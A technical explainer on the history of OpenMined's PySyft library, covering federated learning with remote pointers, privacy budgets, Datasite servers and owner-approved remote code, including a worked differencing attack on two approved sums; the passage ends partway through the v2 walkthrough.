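# PySyft's architecture, from federated learning to remote code approval

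## PySyft 0.2: federated learning with pointers to remote tensors

PySyft is an open-source Python library for computing on data that stays with the organisation holding it. OpenMined, a non-profit foundation with a community of volunteer developers, maintains the library and has rewritten it several times.

PySyft addresses the loss of control that comes with sharing data. A hospital that gives a researcher a copy of its patient records cannot take the copy back. Even if a contract forbids misuse, the hospital then depends on the researcher's honesty and on the security of a computer it does not control. OpenMined's *PySyft*, a beginners' tutorial, also mentions the legal trouble that can follow when data leave their original silo. Most software requires a person to obtain data before computing on them, and the developers argued in the Syft README that this pushes data into central collections.

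PySyft sends the computation to the data instead. The data owner is the person or organisation that holds the private data and decides what others may compute on it and which results they may take away. The data scientist is an outsider who wants an answer from data they are not allowed to see.

OpenMined built the 0.2 releases, current in early 2020, mainly for federated learning, which trains one model on several owners' data by moving the model rather than the data. An April 2020 explainer from the data-science software company Posit describes the usual procedure. Each participant receives a copy of the model, trains it on local data and sends back gradients (numbers indicating how to change each model weight to reduce the error). A central server averages the gradients and applies them to the model.

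Keeping the data in place does not by itself keep them secret, since gradients and finished models both carry traces of the training data. PySyft therefore combined federated learning with other techniques:

- Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result together while each holds only meaningless fragments of the inputs.
- Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on encrypted values and return an encrypted result, which only the holder of the key can read.
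- Differential privacy adds random noise so that a result barely depends on any one person's record. Formally, a randomised computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ for every set of outputs S and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. Smaller ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

A very small question is enough to compare the library's designs. A data owner has a private column, A, holding the values 1, 2 and 3. A data scientist wants the sum. The right answer is 6, and the owner would like to release the 6 without releasing the column. (Even the 6 gives something away: anyone who already knows the 1 and the 2 can work out the 3. Only differential privacy, of the techniques above, deals with that.)

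### Hooks, workers and pointers

PySyft 0.2 extends PyTorch, a deep learning library whose basic object is the tensor, an array of numbers. The code for the sum follows the pattern of PySyft's *The Basic Tools of Private Deep Learning*, the project's introductory notebook:

```python
import torch
import syft as sy

hook = sy.TorchHook(torch)
clinic = sy.VirtualWorker(hook, id="clinic")

A = torch.tensor([1, 2, 3]).send(clinic)
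total = A.sum()
total.get()    # tensor(6)
```

The first PySyft call creates the hook, which replaces PyTorch's own functions with versions that inspect their arguments. According to *PySyft*, the API reference for release 0.2.3a1 (Trask, 2020), the hook keeps each original function under another name (`add` becomes `native_add`), and the replacement runs it if the arguments are ordinary tensors. If an argument is a pointer, the replacement sends the command to the machine where the data are. A data scientist can therefore go on writing normal PyTorch.

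The next line creates a worker. PySyft's *syft.workers.base* defines a worker as, at its core, a collection of objects owned by a certain machine and the rules for exchanging messages with other workers. A virtual worker is a simulation that runs in the data scientist's own process, which is convenient for testing. For separate machines, 0.2 had workers that communicated over network sockets or web sockets. The worker subclasses differ in how they deliver messages, so the same analysis code runs on all of them. The hook also creates a worker for the local machine, named "me".

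`send` serialises the tensor into bytes, transmits them to the clinic's worker and returns a pointer. The pointer holds only metadata: its own identifier, the local worker that owns it, the remote worker that holds the tensor, and the tensor's identifier there.

The data scientist then calls `A.sum()`. The hooked function finds a pointer, so it does no arithmetic locally and instead builds a message containing the name of the operation, the object to operate on, any further arguments and an identifier for the result. The clinic's worker looks up the column, runs PyTorch's native sum and stores the result, 6, in its own collection. The data scientist gets a second pointer, `total`, but still has not seen any of the numbers.

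`total.get()` requests the object itself, and the worker removes the 6 from its collection and sends it. This removal surprises people, and PySyft's *syft.generic.pointers.pointer_tensor* recommends calling `.copy()` first to keep the remote object. By default, deleting a pointer also deletes the remote tensor.

The example, like the tutorial, is artificial because the data scientist typed in the private column. In a real deployment, the owner loads tensors onto their own worker and tags them. The data scientist calls the worker's `search` method with some of those tags and gets back a list of pointers. The remaining steps are the same.

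### Chains of tensors

The design comes from *A generic framework for privacy preserving deep learning* (Ryffel, Trask and colleagues, 2018), whose main abstraction is a chain of objects. The first is a normal PyTorch tensor, and its `child` attribute leads to another object that represents a state or transformation of the data. Each object handles an operation in its own way and passes it to its child. When a user sends a tensor to a remote worker, the whole chain moves there, and an empty PyTorch tensor with a pointer as its child replaces it locally.

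The empty tensor at the top is there because PyTorch did not yet support custom tensor types, according to PySyft's *syft.generic.tensor*. The developers therefore wrapped each of their own types in a native tensor so that PyTorch's layers and loss functions would accept it.

The chain provides a common interface for quite different kinds of privacy. For example, Ryffel and colleagues implemented a form of multi-party computation called secret sharing, using the SPDZ protocol. It works on integers, so one link in the chain (`FixedPrecisionTensor`) converts decimals to integers. With the default of three decimal places, 1, 2 and 3 become 1000, 2000 and 3000. The next link splits each integer into random-looking shares, which are stored on different workers, and holds pointers to them.

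The arithmetic is easier to follow without the scaling and with a small modulus, say 100. Suppose one worker receives the random shares 37, 81 and 5. The other receives 64, 21 and 98, chosen so that each pair adds up to the true value modulo 100. Each worker sums its shares and keeps the remainder after dividing by 100, which gives 23 and 83. These add up to 106, which leaves a remainder of 6. Neither worker has learned anything about column A. The data scientist still calls `sum` and `get`, with extra calls to encode and share the column at the start and to decode the result at the end.

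Multiplication takes more work because the workers need prepared triples of random numbers. In OpenMined's *Encrypted Training with PyTorch + PySyft*, an additional worker, the "crypto provider", supplies such cryptographic material. Some neural network operations have no efficient equivalent on shares, so Ryffel and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling and approximated the activation function with a polynomial. Their implementation also relied on every participant following the protocol. A worker could spoil the result by returning a corrupted share, and the code would not detect it.

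PySyft implemented homomorphic encryption as another tensor type in the chain. The version Trask documents uses the Paillier scheme, which allows adding two encrypted numbers but not multiplying them.

### One round of federated training

Suppose two clinics hold three rows each, and a data scientist wants a model that predicts an outcome y as w times x, where w is the only weight and starts at 1. The first clinic's x values are 1, 2 and 3 (column A), with outcomes 2, 4 and 6. The second clinic's x values are 1, 1 and 2, with outcomes 3, 3 and 6. A round in PySyft 0.2 could go as follows.

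1. The data scientist sends a copy of the model to each clinic's worker and keeps pointers to the copies.
2. Through the pointers, the data scientist applies each copy to the local x values, computes the mean squared error against the local outcomes, and calls PyTorch's `backward` method to obtain the gradient. It comes to about −9.33 at the first clinic and −8 at the second.
3. A training step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight against the gradient, to 1.93 at the first clinic and 1.80 at the second.
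4. The data scientist retrieves both copies with `.get()` and averages them. The next round starts from 1.87.

No row has left either clinic, but the data scientist knows the starting weight and the learning rate, and can therefore recover the gradient of −9.33, which was computed from the first clinic's private rows. With a large model and small batches, gradients can reveal a good deal about the data. Posit's explainer recommends combining them by secret sharing, so that the server sees only their average. The finished model can still leak training data, and differential privacy is the remedy for that.

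At each training step, Ryffel and colleagues' program picked a worker at random and drew a sample from that worker's data. The worker clipped the gradients to limit the influence of unusual records, then added Gaussian noise before sending anything back to the data scientist. An accounting method from earlier work tracked the total privacy loss.

### The 2018 measurements

Ryffel and colleagues tested this on two small standard datasets, using a version of the library more than a year older than release 0.2.3a1. The tasks were predicting house prices with a neural network on Boston Housing and detecting diabetes with a classifier on Pima Indian Diabetes, which has 768 rows and 8 columns. They trained with differential privacy at four strengths, all with δ = 10⁻⁵, and once without it.

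| ε | Boston Housing, mean squared error (lower is better) | Pima, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29.4 | 60.6% |
| 1 | 29.2 | 64.2% |
| 2 | 28.5 | 66.1% |
| 4 | 28.6 | 67.1% |
| no differential privacy | 23.7 | 70.3% |

The housing model loses about a fifth of its accuracy once noise is added, and relaxing ε from 0.5 to 4 recovers very little of it. The diabetes results are weaker than they look, because always answering "no" would be right about 65% of the time on the full Pima dataset, where 500 of the 768 people do not have diabetes. The two most private models score below that.

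Training with differential privacy was also slow at first. The housing error stayed around 500 for the first 50 samples before falling. The paper attributes this delay to clipping and noise.

Running time was the larger problem. Ten epochs (passes through the data) on Boston Housing took 0.22 seconds in plain PyTorch and 10.1 seconds with PySyft's virtual workers, 46 times as long. Virtual workers do not use a network, so this slowdown comes from PySyft's own Python code. Socket workers took 14.6 seconds, with all of them on one machine and therefore almost no network delay. Differential privacy raised the time per batch from 19.8 to 30.0 milliseconds.

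The paper gives no running time or accuracy for encrypted training. According to its abstract, the privacy features other than differential privacy do not affect accuracy. This is credible for plain federated learning, since the arithmetic is the same. But secret sharing rounds numbers and approximates activation functions, and the two tables contain no evidence on whether this affects accuracy.

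### Where the design ran into trouble

Every operation on a pointer requires a message and a reply. Training on one batch takes many such operations to compute each layer, the loss and the gradients, and to update each weight. If a batch takes 100 commands and a round trip between two institutions takes 50 milliseconds, the program waits five seconds. Even reading a remote tensor's shape can require another message when the pointer has no cached copy.

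OpenMined offered two ways to reduce the traffic. A data scientist could send a training configuration and have the worker fit the model on a named local dataset in one go, or they could use a Plan. As OpenMined's *CrypTen Integration into PySyft* describes, the local worker ran a function once on dummy input, recorded each tensor operation in a list, and sent the list to the remote workers to execute. For security, the developers limited Plans to a predefined set of operations so that remote workers would not run arbitrary functions. Recording did not preserve loops, so a loop of five iterations went into the list as five copies of its contents.

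The other difficulty was that an operation works on a pointer only if somebody has written or generated a hooked version of it. TensorFlow, Google's deep learning library, needed its own hook, as OpenMined's *Introducing PySyft TensorFlow* shows. When the developers connected PySyft to CrypTen, Facebook's library for encrypted computation, they found that Plans had been "tensor oriented" and had to add tracing for whole model components. Posit's example model had to omit its final softmax layer because the encrypted version did not exist yet. Much of what analysts do with private data, such as joining tables or running an ordinary Python script, is not a tensor operation.

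By default, nothing stopped a data scientist from skipping the sum and calling `A.get()`. A worker called an `allow` method before releasing an object, but Trask documents that for a normal tensor this method returned true regardless of who made the request. A separate guard checked that commands belonged to the framework, which restricted the code a caller could run but not the tensors they could fetch.

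To protect the column, its owner had to convert it to a `PrivateTensor` with a list of allowed users. A `get` from anyone else then failed with a `GetNotPermittedError`. The request could also include an optional reason, which the PySyft worker documentation describes as an explanation of why the data scientist wants to see the object. The `allow` method did not take this reason as an argument; it received a user and returned yes or no.

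OpenMined warned users in the PySyft README of the period not to protect any data with the code, private or not, because "at present it is very insecure". Some of that insecurity came from the code's immaturity, which more work could fix. The access rule, however, is limited by design because it can specify people but not computations. An owner can put the data scientist on the list for column A, but the data scientist can then fetch the 1, the 2 and the 3 as easily as the 6.

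## PySyft 0.6 to 0.9: from PyGrid Domains to Datasite servers

PySyft 0.3 to 0.5 offered Duet, a mode that connected one data owner directly with one data scientist and let the owner answer requests during the session. Two colleagues, each with a notebook, could work that way, but a hospital has many outside researchers and cannot keep someone constantly available to answer their requests. It also needs accounts that several employees can manage and storage that survives a restart. OpenMined therefore put a permanent server between the owner and the data scientist.

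### PyGrid joins the library

The server software, PyGrid, began as a separate companion to PySyft. OpenMined's *PyGrid* describes an early form in which data owners ran nodes that held their data, and gateways directed data scientists to the nodes with suitable datasets. OpenMined later reorganised its code into one shared repository, a change its *Releases* lists under the second release candidate of 0.5.0, from spring 2021. By 0.6, the server code had its own folder in the PySyft repository. The two packages came to share a version number, and in mid-2024 OpenMined still advised users to use matching versions.

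The merged PyGrid had two kinds of server, Domains and Networks. A Domain belonged to one data owner and held that owner's data. According to OpenMined's *Remote Data Science Part 2*, the Domain's interface let the owner create users, give them permissions and privacy budgets, and see pending requests. A Network server ran outside the owners' institutions and connected several Domains, so that researchers could search their datasets in one place. *Mapping a Data Network for Research* reports that OpenMined added Network servers after talks with Dementias Platform UK and the US Census Bureau. Many government and academic users wanted a coordinating layer that would leave each institution in custody of its own data.

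### Automatic privacy budgets in 0.6 and 0.7

With a permanent server, the data owner and data scientist don't need to be online together, but the data scientist may still wait days for an answer. OpenMined first tried to remove the owner from individual decisions. In *Towards General-purpose Infrastructure for Protecting Scientific Data Under Study*, Trask and Prakash (2021) proposed that the owner set a privacy budget for each data scientist, who could then run any analysis and download the results as long as they stayed within the budget.

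For this to work, the software has to calculate how much each result reveals about each person. In Trask and Prakash's design, a private number carries the formula that produced it, with one variable per person and a public lower and upper bound for each variable. Suppose the 1, 2 and 3 in column A come from three patients, with public bounds of 0 and 5. Their sum has the formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Before release, the server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the privacy loss of patient i is

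α · Lᵢ² · xᵢ² / (2σ²)

Here Lᵢ is the most that the result can change per unit of change in that patient's value, which for a sum is 1. The α comes from Rényi differential privacy, a variant of differential privacy that makes it easier to add up losses over many queries. With α = 2 and σ = 3, the three patients' privacy losses are 0.11, 0.44 and 1. The data scientist gets 6 plus or minus about 3, which is nearly useless, though the same noise would hardly matter for a sum over three thousand patients.

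Products are harder because, when a query multiplies two patients' values, the effect of one value depends on the other, which is private. Trask and Prakash avoided using the private value by assuming the worst case within the public bounds, here a multiplier of 5. The method covered only polynomials, and the formulas could become very large and slow to analyse.

PySyft 0.6 implemented budgets of this kind. *Conducting a Differential Privacy User Study*, by OpenMined's then product lead for PyGrid, describes the procedure. The owner created an account with a `budget`. The data scientist called `publish` on a result, chose σ and received the answer immediately, without anyone's approval. If the query exceeded the budget, the software left some people out of the calculation. With a limit of 0.5 in the example above, it would drop the third patient and add noise to 3 instead of 6. The loss formula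 assigns the greatest loss to large values, so this kind of exclusion can bias a result downwards. A mock-up in *Prototyping a Differential Privacy Dashboard* shows a mean age falling from 39.5 to 38.4 after the software removes some people.

OpenMined tested the 0.6 features with users in November 2021. According to *Conducting a Differential Privacy User Study*, participants learned to call the functions but struggled with the metadata and with choosing a budget. The word "budget" misled them because it suggested something that refills, but released information cannot be taken back. The account omits the number of participants, so it is weak evidence about users in general. Because data scientists using 0.6 had to request an amount of ε for data they could not see, OpenMined concluded that its tools should focus instead on data owners, who know the whole dataset.

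The release date of PySyft 0.6.0 is uncertain. OpenMined had announced it for early December, evidently in 2021, since its features were still in beta that November.

For 0.7, the developers rebuilt the privacy engine. OpenMined's *Releases* says the new engine replaced number-by-number structures with tensors and used JAX, Google's numerical library, for automatic differentiation. It was meant to handle a billion rows, and OpenMined credits a team at Twitter for its help. The dashboard prototype relied on 0.7's ability to manage privacy budgets for each Domain as well as for each data scientist. Domain-wide budgets matter because two researchers who pool their results can learn more than either researcher's budget allows.

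PySyft 0.7 probably dates from the second half of 2022, though the release notes are undated. In September of that year, TensorFlow's *Bridging communities* (2022) presented a proof of concept that connected PySyft to TensorFlow Federated, Google's federated learning library. OpenMined's *Announcing Proof-of-Concept Support for TFF in PySyft 0.7* announced it as part of the 0.7 release. The data scientist logged in to a Domain, sent a model definition with settings such as ten rounds of training and the identifiers of the training data, and received the finished model and its metrics.

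This integration sent whole training jobs to the data, so it needed a way to decide whether each job was safe to run. Notes from an October 2022 meeting (TensorFlow, 2022) describe a range of options. At one extreme, the data owner would inspect and approve each request by hand. At the other, software would require differential privacy, cap ε and δ, and scan the model code for file system operations.

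### Custom code in 0.8

PySyft 0.8 developed the manual option. OpenMined says the release focused on "custom code deployment", and its main additions were a decorator for submitting a Python function, a new request system, and policies on a function's inputs and outputs. In 0.8, a data scientist who wants the sum of column A submits a function that calculates it, and the owner decides whether to approve that function, whereas in 0.2 the owner could approve people but not computations.

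The developers also rebuilt the server "from ground up". A Domain could now run inside an ordinary Python process, with or without a web server, and the same code could later move into containers. In 0.8.1, the developers brought back the execution of single operations on remote objects, as with the 0.2 pointers, and called it "eager execution". They turned it off by default in 0.8.7, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pysyft*, a copy of the later release notes.

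It is less clear what happened to the automatic budgets, because the 0.8.0 notes mention neither the 0.7 engine nor its removal. A later tutorial, OpenMined's *Getting Started with Differential Privacy in PySyft*, states that PySyft has no built-in differential privacy. The researcher adds noise with another library, such as OpenDP, and the two parties track the budget themselves. An owner who relied on `publish` in 0.6 therefore lost a safeguard that the software used to enforce.

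The notes also do not give release dates for 0.8.0 and 0.8.1. Both fall between the 0.7 work of 2022 and the release of 0.9.0, whose files from OpenMined (2024) are dated 1 August 2024.

### The Datasite server in 0.9

With 0.9, OpenMined calls the owner's installation a Datasite, by analogy with a website. A website sends visitors files, while a Datasite sends them "the answer to a question based on those files", as OpenMined's *When data sharing is a Problem, PySyft 0.9 is the Solution* puts it.

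A Datasite is largely the old Domain under a new name. The owner still uploads data, creates accounts and reviews requests, and the `server_type` setting in OpenMined's *Datasite Server* still takes the value "domain". The new term is slightly broader because a Datasite can consist of two servers. Researchers now find data through a DataNet, a registry of Datasites, instead of the old Network. The terms probably changed shortly before 0.9. The notes for 0.8.7 contain an entry that reads only "big rename", and the entries after it mostly use "server" where earlier ones used "node".

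OpenMined's *PySyft Components* describes a client-server design. Owners and data scientists use the same Python client, which gives them access to services on the server, for example those for datasets and projects. For column A, the owner's side looks like this:

```python
import numpy as np
import syft as sy

clinic = sy.orchestra.launch(name="clinic")
owner = clinic.login(email="info@openmined.org", password="changethis")

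column = sy.Asset(name="A", data=np.array([1, 2, 3]),
                  mock=np.array([4, 0, 5]))
owner.upload_dataset(sy.Dataset(name="Clinic data", asset_list=[column]))

owner.users.create(name="Visiting Researcher", email="visitor@example.org",
                   password="a-long-password",
                   password_verify="a-long-password")
```

The `mock` argument supplies fake values for the data scientist to practise on. An account's role determines what its user can do after logging in. The owner can manage data and users, while the visitor can see the mock column and submit code but cannot read the private values. A server may also let people register themselves or enter as guests, and version 0.9.1 added a switch to turn guest sessions off. The default password in the example is public, so an owner has to change it before loading anything private.

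OpenMined offers three forms of deployment:

- **Local development server.** This runs as a Python process on one computer and simulates the containers of a real deployment. It stores data and metadata in a SQLite file named after the server, and a server launched again under the same name loads the old contents unless the user resets it.
- **Single container.** Docker or Podman runs the server as one package. OpenMined recommends this for beginners and for the first stages of a project on a cloud machine.
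- **Full stack on Kubernetes.** Kubernetes is a system for managing many containers, and this form is for production. The server keeps its records in a database and large objects in a separate store, SeaweedFS. It can build new container images for jobs that need particular software, and start more containers when one is too small.

The documentation lists MongoDB as the full stack's database, but the developers replaced it with Postgres in version 0.9.2. The files for that release are dated 30 October 2024 (OpenMined, 2024).

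### One server or two

The owner also has to decide whether outside researchers may connect to the machine that holds the private data, which OpenMined calls the high side. A low-side server holds only mock data, so it can be open to the public. The terms come from the handling of classified information. PySyft's developers were already adding a low-side and high-side setting in the test versions of 0.8.2, before PySyft used the name Datasite.

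In the internet-connected set-up, a single high-side server holds both the mock and the private data, and vetted researchers log in to it directly. This set-up is cheaper to run, and the owner can automate some approvals because requests arrive where the data are. But a stolen password or a flaw in the server exposes a machine that holds patient records.

The air-gapped set-up uses a server on each side with no connection between them. A request for the sum of column A goes as follows.

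1. The owner puts the mock column, 4, 0 and 5, on the low side and keeps the real one on the high side.
2. The data scientist logs in to the low side, writes a function that adds up a column and tests it on the mock values. It returns 9, and the data scientist submits it.
3. The owner transfers the request to the high side. OpenMined calls this syncing.
4. On the high side, the owner reads the code, runs it on the real column and gets 6.
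5. The owner checks the result and approves its transfer to the low side.
6. The data scientist logs in to the low side again and collects the 6.

The data scientist never connects to the high side. This arrangement takes up the owner's time, because a person has to review what crosses the gap, and each corrected version of the function needs another round of review.

OpenMined took the idea for the syncing rules from the Bell-LaPadula model, developed in the 1970s for military systems. The model's two main rules let information flow only from lower to higher classification levels. Users may not read documents classified above their clearance, and they may not write to a level below the one they are working at. The second rule stops an official, or a malicious program the official is running, from copying a secret into an unclassified file.

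PySyft cannot apply this strictly, because the data scientist would never receive an answer. Sending the 6 to the low side is a downward write, which the model forbids. OpenMined therefore lets material move from low to high with minimal checks but requires stronger checks from high to low, where the owner acts as the trusted person who may declassify material. The developers built a comparison tool for this, and in 0.8.7 they added a warning that appears when private data are about to cross.

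The air-gapped set-up still has risks, although OpenMined's documentation lists "None" under "Risks". Bell-LaPadula protects secrecy but does not ensure that what moves upwards is trustworthy, and in PySyft that is a stranger's code on its way to the most sensitive machine. The air gap keeps intruders out, but the owner may still approve a result that reveals more than it seems to, so what gets out depends on the quality of the review.

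### Federated learning becomes one application

OpenMined wrote in the 0.9 announcement that the release was "moving beyond the focus of past releases as Federated Learning library". The broader aim is remote data science, OpenMined's term for sending any analysis to data held elsewhere and getting back only the permitted result. The term was already in use in the days of PyGrid Domains, and 0.8 had centred the library on custom code, so much of the change came before the announcement.

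A data scientist can still do federated learning by writing a loop over several Datasites. In OpenMined's *Federated Learning in 10 Lines of code, with PySyft*, each Datasite holds heart disease data from a different source and a function that trains a model on that data. The data scientist's program calls this function at every site and averages the returned parameters. The two clinics in the earlier example would each receive one call per round instead of a message for every tensor operation, but the weights they return would reveal as much as in 0.2.

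The tutorial's model performed no better than guessing on the data from Zurich and Basel. OpenMined plausibly attributes this to sparse data and a simple linear model. The example is a demonstration of the programming interface rather than a medical result.

### LinkedIn and Dailymotion

The best evidence that organisations could use such a server comes from the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and technology companies formed after the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand. Its members wanted outside researchers to study recommendation algorithms, but the platforms' data contained personal information and trade secrets. *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, reports that OpenMined installed its software at LinkedIn and Dailymotion and that four external researchers sent queries and received results. This phase of the project ended on 11 November 2023. The case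 study calls the installation a "Domain Server" and gives no version number.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the work at Dailymotion in more detail. The company uploaded data that linked each video's title and tags to how strongly its algorithm recommended the video, and gave the researchers mock data. The researchers proposed to test whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and submitted their code with an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content.

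Outsiders thus obtained a substantive finding from data they could not see. The accounts differ on how the data were protected. The case study describes a differential privacy budget that PySyft enforced automatically, whereas Beers and Toner mention only the company's review. Both may be right, since the case study lists both manual and automatic methods that OpenMined built. It does not explain which method protected which query.

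The case study concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI systems, but four researchers at two companies are too few to support that conclusion. According to the same page, PySyft was not ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help, a warning the developers repeated in the notes for 0.9.1. The companies had also agreed to take part. Beers and Toner point out that in every deployment so far the owner could refuse any question, and they suggest legislation for cases where a company does not want the answer known.

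## Remote code approval in PySyft 0.9 and v2

Outsiders can learn from a Datasite only through requests that its owner has approved. OpenMined's tutorial for PySyft 0.9 follows one request from both sides. In it, Owen manages a cancer research centre's data, and Rachel, a researcher elsewhere, wants to know how accurately a simple model can classify the centre's breast cancer cases.

### Rachel's request

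Owen uploads two tables, one with measurements and one with the labels the model should predict. Each has a private version and a mock version, which contains fake values in the same format. In OpenMined's *Part 3*, Rachel can open the mock tables, but PySyft blocks her from opening the private ones.

Using the mock tables, she writes a function that sets aside a quarter of the rows for testing, rescales the measurements and trains a logistic regression on the rest. It returns the model's accuracy on both the training and test rows. Once the function works, she wraps it with `sy.syft_function_single_use` and names the two tables it will use. This makes it a Syft function, a Python function that PySyft can accept for remote execution.

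Rachel submits the function as part of a project, with a short description of her study so that Owen knows what the code is for. The function becomes a code request with the status "pending". If she tries to run the function on the private data before Owen decides, PySyft returns an error.

OpenMined's *Part 4* continues with Owen, who opens the request, reads the code and runs it on both versions of the data.

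| Data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mock | 0.674 | 0.587 |
| Real | 0.986 | 0.972 |

Rachel's code fixes the random seed, so the mock results match her own exactly. The match confirms that the function behaves on Owen's server as it did on her computer.

Results from the mock data are not evidence about breast cancer, however. Mock tables need the right columns and data types, but they need not preserve the relationship between the measurements and the labels, which is what the model has to learn. OpenMined's introductory tutorial warns that any result from mock data is "completely meaningless" for the research question. If Rachel had relied on the mock score of 0.587, she would have thought the measurements nearly useless, but on the real data the model classifies 139 of 143 test rows correctly.

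After Owen approves the request, Rachel can call the function on the private tables and download the two accuracies with `.get()`. In PySyft 0.2, `.get()` could fetch the private column itself, but here she gets only the output of the function Owen approved.

### Writing a function for someone else's server

A Syft function runs on the server, without access to the notebook where the data scientist wrote it. OpenMined's *Code API (.code)* therefore tells data scientists to make the function self-contained, with all constants, helper functions and imports inside its body. A function that uses a constant defined one line above it may work in the notebook, but the constant does not exist on the server. PySyft does not catch this mistake at submission. In the guide's examples of what to avoid, the decorator still reports success.

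Self-contained code also makes the owner's review easier, because the request shows everything the data scientist wrote. The owner still has to trust the libraries the code imports.

PySyft returns only data types that it can serialise, including numbers, NumPy arrays and pandas tables. A data scientist who wants a chart has to convert it to bytes first. These technical limits do not protect privacy, since a complete table of patient records is a valid return value.

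OpenMined's tutorial says that sharing mock data poses "no risks" to the owner, but that depends on how the owner creates the mock data. In the code guide, the private column holds 1, 2 and 3, and the mock column holds 1, 2 and 1. Two of the three private values are therefore public, in the correct rows, although a data scientist would not know which ones are real.

### Policies and automatic approval

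Each Syft function carries two kinds of rules. The input policy fixes which data it may use. With `ExactMatch`, the usual choice, an approved function runs only on the assets named in the request. The output policy limits how often the function may run and can fix the form of its results. The decorator Rachel used combines `ExactMatch` with a limit of one run. For column A, where `A` stands for the asset on the server, the code is short:

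```python
@sy.syft_function_single_use(column=A)
def total(column):
    return column.sum()
```

Neither rule depends on what the function calculates. The sample function in OpenMined's *Requests API (.requests)* returns `x + 1`. The guide shows the owner's commands for approving the request and for denying it with the reason "This imposes privacy risks". Denying it is right for a private column, because anyone who receives the results can subtract 1 from each to recover the original values.

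An owner can automate part of this judgement by writing a custom policy in Python. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* builds one that lets an approved function run up to ten times and releases only named parts of its output. OpenMined suggests that other policies could release only aggregated results, limit the amount of data or enforce a privacy budget, but 0.9 does not include these by default. The example in *Syft Code Policies* does not show the policy controlling a private result. When the data scientist runs the approved function, PySyft reports that she lacks permission to see private data and returns the mock values 4, 5 and 6.

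An owner can also configure a server to approve everything. OpenMined's introductory tutorial uses such a server, with a note that this places no limit on the queries an outsider can submit. This setting suits a demonstration but would defeat the purpose of a Datasite that holds real patient records.

### Two approved sums

Suppose the owner of column A approves `total` and the data scientist receives 6. A week later, the data scientist submits another function:

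```python
@sy.syft_function_single_use(column=A)
def later_total(column):
    return column[1:].sum()
```

This one skips the first row and returns 5. The data scientist subtracts 5 from 6 and learns that the first patient's value is 1. A third sum without the second row would return 4, which reveals the other two values.

PySyft enforced its rules correctly, since both functions used the named asset and each ran once. But `ExactMatch` applies to the whole asset, so a function can still select rows within it, and the limit of one run applies to each function separately. The second request might not look suspicious. A sum over all patients and a sum over patients admitted after 1 January differ by one person's value if only one patient was admitted on or before that date. Two researchers could also submit one request each and compare their answers.

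Even the air-gapped set-up, for which OpenMined lists no risks, does not help, because the owner would approve transferring the 6 and later the 5. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems*, Beers and Toner write that researchers receive answers "without learning anything else" about the owner's systems. That is true only if "anything else" excludes what the researchers can work out from the answers.

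An owner should not judge each request in isolation and can supplement the review with other safeguards, but PySyft 0.9 leaves most of this work to the owner.

| Safeguard | Effect on the two sums | Does 0.9 supply it by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing requests together | The owner can notice the missing row and refuse the second sum | Only the request records; the owner compares them by hand |
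| A limit on queries per researcher | Blocks the second sum if the limit is one | No, it needs custom code |
| A minimum number of rows per answer | Blocks the second sum only if the minimum is three | No, it needs custom code |
| Differential privacy | Hides the difference in noise | No, it needs another library, such as OpenDP |

Joint review is practical for a handful of requests. PySyft records who made each request, when they made it and how its status changed, so the owner can look up earlier ones. With hundreds of requests from several institutions, a person is unlikely to spot every pair of requests that differ by one patient.

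Differential privacy deals with the problem more directly. OpenMined's guide suggests that an owner ask whether removing one person's data would change the result, and the second sum leaves out one person. If the server added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each sum, the noise in the difference would have a standard deviation of about 4.2, too large to reveal a value of 1. But if the data scientist could repeat both queries 100 times with fresh noise and average the answers, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.4. The owner therefore needs a budget that limits the total privacy loss, which 0.9 does not track.

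The owner also has to check that the code will not harm the server. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Syft package* (2026) warns that PySyft 0.9.5 and earlier run approved code inside the server process with insufficient sandboxing and do not check it for dangerous operations such as file access. When Owen runs Rachel's code in the tutorial, even on mock data, PySyft warns that it "could be UNSAFE", so he needs to read it before the first test run.

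### The FL-Net assessment

*Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm et al., September 2026) compared 14 federated learning frameworks against five requirements for research across hospitals. PySyft did best on data owners' control over their data.

| Requirement | PySyft's rating |
|---|---|
| Converting each hospital's data to a common format | Not met |
| Secure, auditable access under the owner's control | Fully met |
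| Reusable and versioned workflows | Partly met |
| Finding suitable patient groups before training | Partly met |
| Tracing approvals, versions and results | Partly met |

Süwer and colleagues credit PySyft with code requests that are reusable and cannot be altered after submission, but the design has no versioning. If Rachel corrects and resubmits her function, PySyft does not show Owen the new request as version two of the old one. Results also lose their link to the request when the data scientist retrieves them, so a file that contains only a 5 does not show that the code skipped a row. This makes it harder for another researcher to reproduce the result, and for an owner to work out later what a set of released answers reveals in combination.

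The full rating for owner control looks generous. The criteria require isolated execution and a log of every external interaction with patient data, but Süwer and colleagues justify the rating only by noting that owners control access and approve computations. GitLab's advisory gives reason to doubt the isolation, at least up to version 0.9.5. Süwer and colleagues based their ratings on published descriptions and did not test the frameworks. They also chose the requirements themselves, and their own system, FL-Net, is the only one that meets all five. They say they did not intend the comparison as a ranking.

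### PySyft v2: jobs as files

The next redesign keeps code approval but removes the Datasite server. *PySyft v2*, OpenMined's README for the project as of July 2026, describes how data owners and data scientists exchange files through cloud storage instead. OpenMined distributes the system as a package named syft-client. The package's PyPI page, *Syft-client*, gives almost the same description but does not use the v2 name.

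The new version grew out of SyftBox, OpenMined's earlier network for synchronising files between participants. In mid-2025, OpenMined's *Syft Code Queue* (2025) let users submit code to SyftBox participants, with manual approval of every execution. SyftBox still relied on a central synchronisation server run by OpenMined. According to OpenMined's *Google Drive Guides*, syft-client replaces that server with storage services the participants already use, and a "datasite" is now a participant and their synced files. Google Drive is the default service and, according to the package page, the one that works today.

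A request for the sum of column A now goes as follows.

1. The data scientist adds the owner as a peer, and the owner approves the connection. No data flow before this.
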